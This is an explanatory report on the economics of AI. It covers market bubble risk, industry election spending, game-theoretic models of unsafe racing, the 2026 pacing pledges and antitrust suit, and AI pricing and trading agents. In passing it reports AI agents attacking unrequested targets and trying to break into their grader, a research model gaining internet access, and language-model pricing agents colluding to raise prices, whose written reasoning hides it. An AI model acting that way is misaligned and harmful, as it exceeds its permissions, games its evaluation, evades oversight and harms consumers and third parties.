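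But shares are still expensive by historical standards, and the extra return investors can expect from them over safe bonds is near the bottom of its usual range. Investment may soon outpace the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB compared AI with the dot-com bubble. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB also warned that competition from cheaper AI models could disappoint investors. AI could then become as useful as its supporters hope, with most of the benefit going to customers through low prices.

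Whether today's share prices are reasonable depends largely on where profits come from. A chip maker's profits come largely from other companies' investment spending. If paying users fund that spending, the profits are good evidence that share prices are reasonable. If loans and circular deals fund it, these are profits that a bubble would also produce, so a modest share price relative to them is little reassurance. The available figures do not separate the two sources of funding well enough to show which case applies.

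The growth of debt makes AI a greater financial risk whether or not it is a bubble. Prices can be sensible given what people know and still fall by a quarter when they learn more. Such a fall would hurt shareholders who had borrowed nothing, but it would wipe out those whose holdings were worth at least four times their own money, and force other borrowers to sell.

Professional investors are aware of this. In autumn 2025, 30 per cent of the Federal Reserve's market contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The share rose to 50 per cent in spring 2026 and 87 per cent that autumn. The latest survey covered only 23 people, and some were worried about cyberattacks as well as share prices. But investment continued despite their worry, as one would expect if many professionals think it is safer to stay with the crowd.

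### Money and political influence

Concentrated money can also influence the rules that markets work under. Suppose a proposed rule would cost five companies $100 million each and give 100 million people a benefit worth $10 each. Its total benefit would be $1 billion, twice its total cost. Yet each company has reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while no member of the public has reason to spend more than $10 defending it. This is a collective-action problem, and five companies can overcome it much more easily than 100 million people can.

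*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence on whether such advantages decide policy. They checked whether the changes to American policy proposed in 1,779 survey questions between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years. A change happened about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Organised interest groups also had a clear effect. After accounting for these groups and the views of affluent people, Gilens and Page found that the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

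News reports that the United States was an oligarchy went well beyond the evidence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle group 47 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir noted that the original statistical model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes and could understate ordinary people's influence.

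Gilens and Page can fairly answer that getting what you want because richer people want it too is not influence. But the two groups they compare disagree so rarely that it is hard to measure how much influence either has. Their "affluent" group also represented people at the 90th percentile of income, many of them doctors and managers who never make a large donation, so the study provides little evidence about what a few very rich donors or companies can achieve.

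The AI industry spent money on the American elections of 2026 mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim of the industry's spending as blocking state rules on AI and punishing lawmakers who push for them. A rival network, Public First, opposed the campaign against regulation.

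*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked spending by two networks of AI super PACs, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Only 5 per cent of the super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, as did their biggest bet of that election, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

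These results show that money cannot reliably buy a seat, especially when voters dislike its source. They are weaker evidence about its influence on policy. Donors choose their races, so a defeat may only mean that they chose a difficult one. We also can't tell from a single primary whether Bores would have won without the spending. A campaign to punish one lawmaker can succeed even if it changes no election, because other lawmakers may decide not to propose similar bills.

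Voters can punish a candidate for taking an industry's money only if they know about it. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

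## How do money and competition shape AI companies' choices about safety?

The AI companies whose backers spent heavily on the 2026 elections were also racing one another to build better models. Checking a model for dangerous behaviour takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. Much like an apple grower facing blight, a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) therefore bears the full burden of its own caution, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

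### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how cautious teams would be in a race to build the first very powerful AI. In their model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

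Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for hostility. Teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1.

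If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and hostility is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. If the leader chose 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to overtake, which would be worth less than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. So 0.4 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. In general, this limit is the lead divided by the hostility, so it is close to zero when two teams are evenly matched.

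The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when *µ* is 1. At that value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
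| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk here. However, more teams can lower it if skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and they seldom win. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and one that knows a rival is close behind must cut its precautions to stay ahead.

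These percentages are not estimates of real danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, a tiny lead wins everything, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and can cause harm without being in the lead. The model also leaves out customers, courts and governments that might reward safety. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, varies how much a small lead matters.

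The finding that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous looks the least secure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hit both. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of race. In a one-off race, a team that knows a rival's strength can work out how much safety to give up. In a longer race, firms that have agreed to go slowly need to see that nobody has secretly sped up. An outside inspector could provide that assurance without revealing how strong each company's models are, by reporting only whether the company has kept its promises.

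In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but they added to a risk that could reach a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The opponent's choices, early habits and fear of falling behind helped to explain unsafe choices, which did not simply reflect a taste for risk. The players bore this risk themselves, whereas a company whose mistakes mainly harm other people has less reason to be careful.

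### What was pushing the companies in 2026

The large sums AI companies have already committed add to the pressure on them. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that scaling up AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years. Part of this is borrowed, and a company that borrows $100 billion at 6 per cent owes $500 million a month in interest, whether or not its next model is ready. During a delay, its computers can still serve customers of the current model, but those customers may leave if a rival offers a better one.

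Customers may also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often for less than a frontier company charges. Mills notes that some customers also regard these models as safer. If the leading companies agreed among themselves to slow down, developers of open-weight models would still be free to continue.

Stock-market listings add to the pressure. In September 2026 both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that Mills puts in the trillions of dollars. Investors who pay that much expect a stream of better models. OpenAI then postponed its listing beyond the end of the year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay, but Altman's explanation makes sense only if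 public shareholders would have made caution harder.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader whose hostility is 1 can likewise have a safety level equal to its lead but no higher. President Donald Trump has also described AI as a contest to be won, writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

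### September 2026

In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The day before Anthropic published this view, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. The two companies' positions moved closer in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI threatened humanity.

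On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the work of building its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that act towards a goal with little human direction) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

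His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the model Grok, endorsed the essay within about an hour. Altman followed at lunchtime and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, in the evening. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also called the outside evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too.

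An AI company can endorse a slower pace without giving anything up, and it still has the same reasons to hurry. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made this point by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down now, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay had been a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

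Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. But on 29 September he brought technology leaders to the White House to sign an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement by six companies covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. So the government encouraged some of the checks Amodei wanted, but not the slower pace they were meant to support.

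### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, before the accord, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. They allege that the competing companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers would get less for their money. They want damages of three times their losses and an order to stop the companies from coordinating.

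The plaintiffs built their case from public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for certain conversations about safety, but no such waiver existed. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this sequence shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They cite no leaked documents and do not claim that the fears about safety are fake.

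A company may lawfully copy a rival if it decides to on its own. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that point to an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour. The posts of 12 September set no speed, date or penalty, so they are rather weak evidence of an agreement. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies, though rivals can work together on safety tests without limiting how fast any of them moves. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which will be difficult if the models kept improving as fast as before.

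If there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept the danger of competition as a defence. This helps explain why the subscribers can accept that the companies' fears are sincere without weakening their own case.

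The case was still at its first stage on 3 October, when *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) was last updated. The court had not certified a class, which it must do before the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers, and nobody could claim any money yet.

### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

The argument for exempting AI companies' safety agreements from antitrust law (the American term for the law against cartels) is the same as the argument for the growers' contract. If a six-week delay would cost a company $2 billion in lost customers when it delayed alone, but nothing when its rivals delayed too, and its managers valued the extra safety at $1 billion, no company would delay alone, but all of them would sign an agreement to delay together. A law forbidding that agreement would get the product to customers sooner but leave everyone exposed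 to more danger. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

But a similar agreement can be profitable even when there is no danger. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on research, largely to keep up with one another. If they all agree to spend $15 billion, each saves $5 billion, and customers wait longer for better models. Companies would gladly sign this agreement even if AI were perfectly safe, so their willingness to sign is weak evidence that it serves safety. Slowing down together also tends to keep the leading company ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to list its shares, and asks whether the industry should set its own pace.

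An agreement among the companies might not go far enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides a company's reasons for racing into three: how heavily it discounts the future, how much of the danger falls on others, and what it gains by beating its rivals. An agreement would remove much of the third reason, but the public would still bear danger that none of the companies pays for, so a pace that suits the companies could still be too fast for everyone else.

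The terms of an exemption therefore determine how much it would protect a cartel. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that in Amodei's version, the government could permit the conversations without taking part in them. That seems to place too much trust in the companies. Officials could instead approve each agreement, bar discussion of prices and customers, and let the permission expire after a year or two. Outside evaluators could check that companies use a delay for safety work, although Mills reports doubts about the independence of some evaluators because of their close ties to the industry.

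A law that made every company wait would avoid the problem, because obeying a law is not a private agreement. It would also bind a company that refused to sign an agreement. The subscribers say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Several bills are before Congress, but in September the president opposed regulation. An exemption would also need the federal government's consent, so it is not obviously easier to get.

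The suit may discourage people from asking a useful question in public, which is whether a conversation is legal. If asking counts as evidence of guilt, company lawyers will advise against it. The suit does not stop a company from slowing down by itself.

### Did the companies slow down?

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. The first pause, reported by Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), began in August, before Amodei's essay, and was to cover part of the company's training for two weeks. The second came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, as *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. Unlike an essay, these pauses interrupted work in progress. But the second was a response to an accident and lasted less than two weeks, so it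 is poor evidence that OpenAI had decided to go more slowly in general.

Anthropic's delay was closer to what Amodei had proposed. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out further principles and reported that the company had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models. It promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make later ones more capable.

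Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. If dangerously capable models are six generations away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to only 84 days.

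Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's reply to this kind of criticism. He says six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead, which limits how long the company can delay training, while Häggström compares it with the time needed to make AI safe, which close competition does not shorten.

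A third comparison is with the pace of AI progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and tracks the length at which models succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows by about 9 per cent in 14 days, 30 per cent in six weeks, and 46 to 77 per cent in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. The 14-day wait probably prevents less than 9 per cent growth, since researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

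METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. By that estimate, the company was speeding up when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. METR made the estimate in October, before the postponed training run was due to start, which was too early to measure whether the delay worked.

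AI companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two months after Altman's endorsement. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 that month. Companies had probably trained some of these models before September, and a company can release a finished model while taking longer over the next one. But no public evidence shows that the industry as a whole slowed down.

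Reports from inside the companies suggest that public releases are an incomplete guide to AI development. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and still gives talks to AI companies' staff, had told Mills that they kept asking themselves whether they should stop. These accounts do not show how many employees are worried, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But if the accounts are right, a company could withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. The public would see fewer releases while the race continued at full speed. Anthropic's 14-day rule addresses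 this problem directly, but only for that period.

So the companies delayed some steps by weeks, mostly on their own initiative or after accidents. That is more than a strict reading of the orchard example would predict, since a grower there never treats alone. It is about what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict for a leader that can use part of its lead for safety but not all of it.

### Do warnings sell AI?

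The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has argued that warnings of danger may be profitable. A company that says its product might take over the internet also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Warnings can also lead to rules that a rich company can follow more easily than a small one, as Sacks suspected. Karpf notes that at about the time of the essay, Anthropic was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

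A company can profit from a warning that is true and sincerely meant, just as smoke alarm makers profit from fear of a real danger. The company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than whether it profits. But if a warning adds $10 billion to its market value and the delay that makes the warning believable costs $5 billion, even an entirely cynical company would issue the warning and accept the delay. Only sacrifices larger than the likely gain are good evidence of sincerity, and outsiders can't measure the sacrifice or the gain with any confidence.

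Share prices don't show whether AI companies warn of danger for profit. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delay, but the week before they had fallen below their original price of $83, and many other things affect the price of a newly listed share. Warnings can also harm companies, and have led to a lawsuit and calls in Congress for a crackdown. Evidence that doesn't depend on a chief executive's motives, such as the attacks by OpenAI's agents and METR's measurements, is a better reason to take the danger seriously. Still, companies may profit from their warnings, which is a good reason not to let them decide by themselves what should be done.

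### Can the market reward safety?

Competition might also favour careful companies. Nick Reese, a former US security official quoted by ABC News, suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and do not crash. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which competition already rewards care to some extent. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

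Amodei's account is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them, but he is describing his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds two faults with it. First, candidates who want a job at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it wants to hear about. Second, a company has most influence over others when it leads, so it must keep racing to set an example, which pushes everyone else to go faster. Amodei admits the second problem.

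Airlines also differ from AI companies in that a crash is visible, investigators can usually find its cause, and the victims are mostly the airline's own customers. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked organisations that had not chosen to use them. Customers will punish a company whose model deletes their files, but they have much less reason to punish one whose model puts strangers at risk. They also can't punish a company for a risk that hasn't yet caused harm. Reputation should therefore do more to prevent everyday faults than rare disasters.

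The law could make companies pay for harm to strangers. Critics of regulation, including Trump, point out that companies could face civil or even criminal liability if they fail to make their products safe. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Like the shareholders who could lose only their $10 million, it has too little reason to guard against a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth. It would have the right incentive to prevent harm it could pay for in full, provided that the victims could prove who was at fault.

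Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about many things, including whether the leading companies are anywhere near careful enough, but both want to keep liability and think it is not enough on its own.

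## What happens when AI agents set prices, trade and persuade?

Firms have begun to use AI systems to set prices, trade on financial markets and write advertisements. These systems compete with one another on their owners' behalf. Each may do exactly what its owner asked and still help cause harm, because the result also depends on how the others react.

### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

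Tacit collusion happens when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. For example, two petrol stations in a village might each choose a high or a low price every day. The table shows one station's daily profit in euros.

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 100 | 20 |
| Own price is low | 160 | 60 |

On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, so both stations should end up with 60. The apple growers had the same problem, except that here customers benefit when the stations fail to cooperate.

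But the stations compete again tomorrow. Suppose a station that cuts its price faces a price war for the next two days. Over three days it earns 160 + 60 + 60 = 280, less than the 300 it could have earned by leaving its price alone. The threat of a short price war is therefore enough to keep both prices high.

The threat of a price war deters price cuts better if the rival reacts quickly. If a station cuts its price and its rival takes a week to notice, the station earns an extra €420 first, and the price war would have to last 11 days to wipe out that gain. If the rival uses software that responds within an hour, the extra profit is only €2.50, and two hours of low prices cancel it.

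Software can discover this strategy by trial and error. In a method called Q-learning, a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge, for each combination of yesterday's prices. On most days the program charges the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally it tries another at random. It then replaces the old estimate for the price it charged with (1 − *a*) × the old estimate + *a* × (today's profit + *d* × the highest estimate for tomorrow). Here *a* is the speed of learning and *d* is today's value of a euro received tomorrow.

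Suppose both programs are charging the high price and one tries the low price at random. It earns 160, so its estimate of the profit from a price cut goes up. But the other program has already learned that it earns more by matching a cut than by keeping its price high, so it lowers its price too. Profits fall to 60 until both programs return to the high price, and the first program's estimate falls. After enough of these episodes, neither program cuts its price except as an experiment, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they never communicated.

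Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simulated pricing programs could learn to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts for a limited time. But these programs often need long training, and a competitor may be able to exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would get the same result.

### German petrol stations

Germany makes petrol stations disclose their prices, so researchers and rival stations' software can follow every change. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies how this software affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

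Stations do not announce that they use such software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how often each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how closely its prices followed the cost of crude oil and the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

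Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise it for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in an article of the same title that adopting the software raised margins by about 15 per cent. Margins did not rise at stations with no local rival, as they should have if the software worked without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in places where none had. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, that increase would add about €1.60 to the cost of filling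 a 50-litre tank.

Adopters also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which makes undercutting unprofitable, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the others put the rise at 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent where the only two local stations both adopted pricing software. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If the stations did, the supplier might have passed information between them, as the organiser of a cartel would. American landlords who used RealPage's rent-setting software have faced lawsuits over a similar arrangement. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that the German firms did anything wrong, and in most countries a firm does not break competition law by deciding on its own to use pricing software.

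### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without special training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans to use in later rounds, and chose a price.

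Fish and colleagues told AI agents to set prices that would maximize long-run profit. In some runs they also warned the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and in others they mentioned that undercutting a competitor could increase sales. The agents set prices above the competitive level in both cases, but prices were much higher with the warning, and sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose.

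The agents' plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers reran the simulation from an earlier round with text about avoiding a price war added to one agent's plan, and that agent charged more.

Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. With the warning about profitability, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then tried telling the agents not to collude, which reduced prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them further.

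Sellers in these experiments are usually identical, but real competitors seldom are, and their differences should make collusion harder, as they do in the village. Suppose a price cut there starts a permanent price war. Keeping the high price is worth 100/(1 − *d*), and cutting it is worth 160 + 60*d*/(1 − *d*), so a station keeps the high price only if *d* is at least 0.6. A station less patient than that will cut its price, and its patient rival then gains nothing by holding back. The threshold rises to 0.75 if each day's cut has only an even chance of being noticed.

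In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions with DeepSeek-R1 agents, instructing some to be patient and others to be short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
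| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on high prices, but their prices ended up further above the competitive level. Five sellers never reached stable collusion.

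A market may therefore be fairly safe when many different firms write their own instructions, but it looks more dangerous when three firms rent the same model and all tell it to maximise long-run profit. The evidence that language models collude still comes from simulations. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues point out that such uses are too recent to have produced much public data.

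Reading what the agents write may not reveal collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the model whose written reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. An inspector reading that model's notes might find only sensible remarks about profit and no sign of a conspiracy.

### The flash crash of 2010

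There is also a real precedent in automated trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones, an index of large American companies, fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. Much of the fall happened within minutes, and prices recovered most of it within about half an hour.

The US regulators' report on the crash described a fund using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If reselling tripled the volume, it would sell 2,700, even though no more people wanted to buy. The fall ended after a five-second pause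 in trading. Prosecutors later also blamed a British trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) lists the crash among episodes driven by human irrationality. It fits that list badly, because a program that ignores the price isn't acting on emotion. The program's rule was reasonable as long as heavy trading meant there were plenty of willing buyers, but it became dangerous when other programs' trading meant this was no longer true.

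### Do language models form bubbles?

Language models can change their approach as a market moves, so they might avoid such a simple mistake. Researchers have tested them in versions of the experimental markets where people pay far too much for shares of known value.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each of 20 identical agents 100 units of cash and four shares. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 per round, and cash earned 5 per cent interest. After 30 rounds, the researchers bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

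Henning and colleagues concluded that language models usually trade close to fundamental value. The typical gap between price and value was less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, about 4 for Grok-2 and about 5 for GPT-3.5. The gap was about 21 for the average price across 19 human markets. But each model traded in only three markets, and a bubble formed in one of three further markets that mixed the models.

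Two papers from April 2026 cast doubt on that conclusion. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used nearly the same rules, with 20 rounds and 14 models. DeepSeek V3 priced the shares almost perfectly. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini, the typical gap was more than 10. The newer Llama 3.3 70B made almost no error, so results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of market, in which six agents only forecast the price and their forecasts determine it. The price in each round is the average forecast for the next round plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so a shared forecast far above the fundamental value is still nearly accurate.

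Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Three stayed at or near 60, which was the asset's actual value, and the other seven neither formed bubbles nor forecast as a fully rational trader would. The bubbles tended to come from models of middling ability, which could project a rising trend but did not work out what the asset was worth. One of them, Qwen3-14B, stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

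| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' task | Trade shares and forecast prices | Trade shares and forecast prices | Forecast prices only |
| Models | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| What holds prices down | Limited cash and a final payment of 14 | Limited cash and a final payment of 14 | A limit of 1,000 on forecasts |
| Markets with a single model | Mostly near value, with some modest bubbles | From almost no error to severe overpricing | Bubbles with 5 models out of 15 |

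Much of the disagreement is explained by the choice of model, since results varied widely between models even under the same rules. The rules also matter, as GPT-4o Mini badly overpriced shares in Ouyang and Sui's market but never produced a bubble in the forecasting market.

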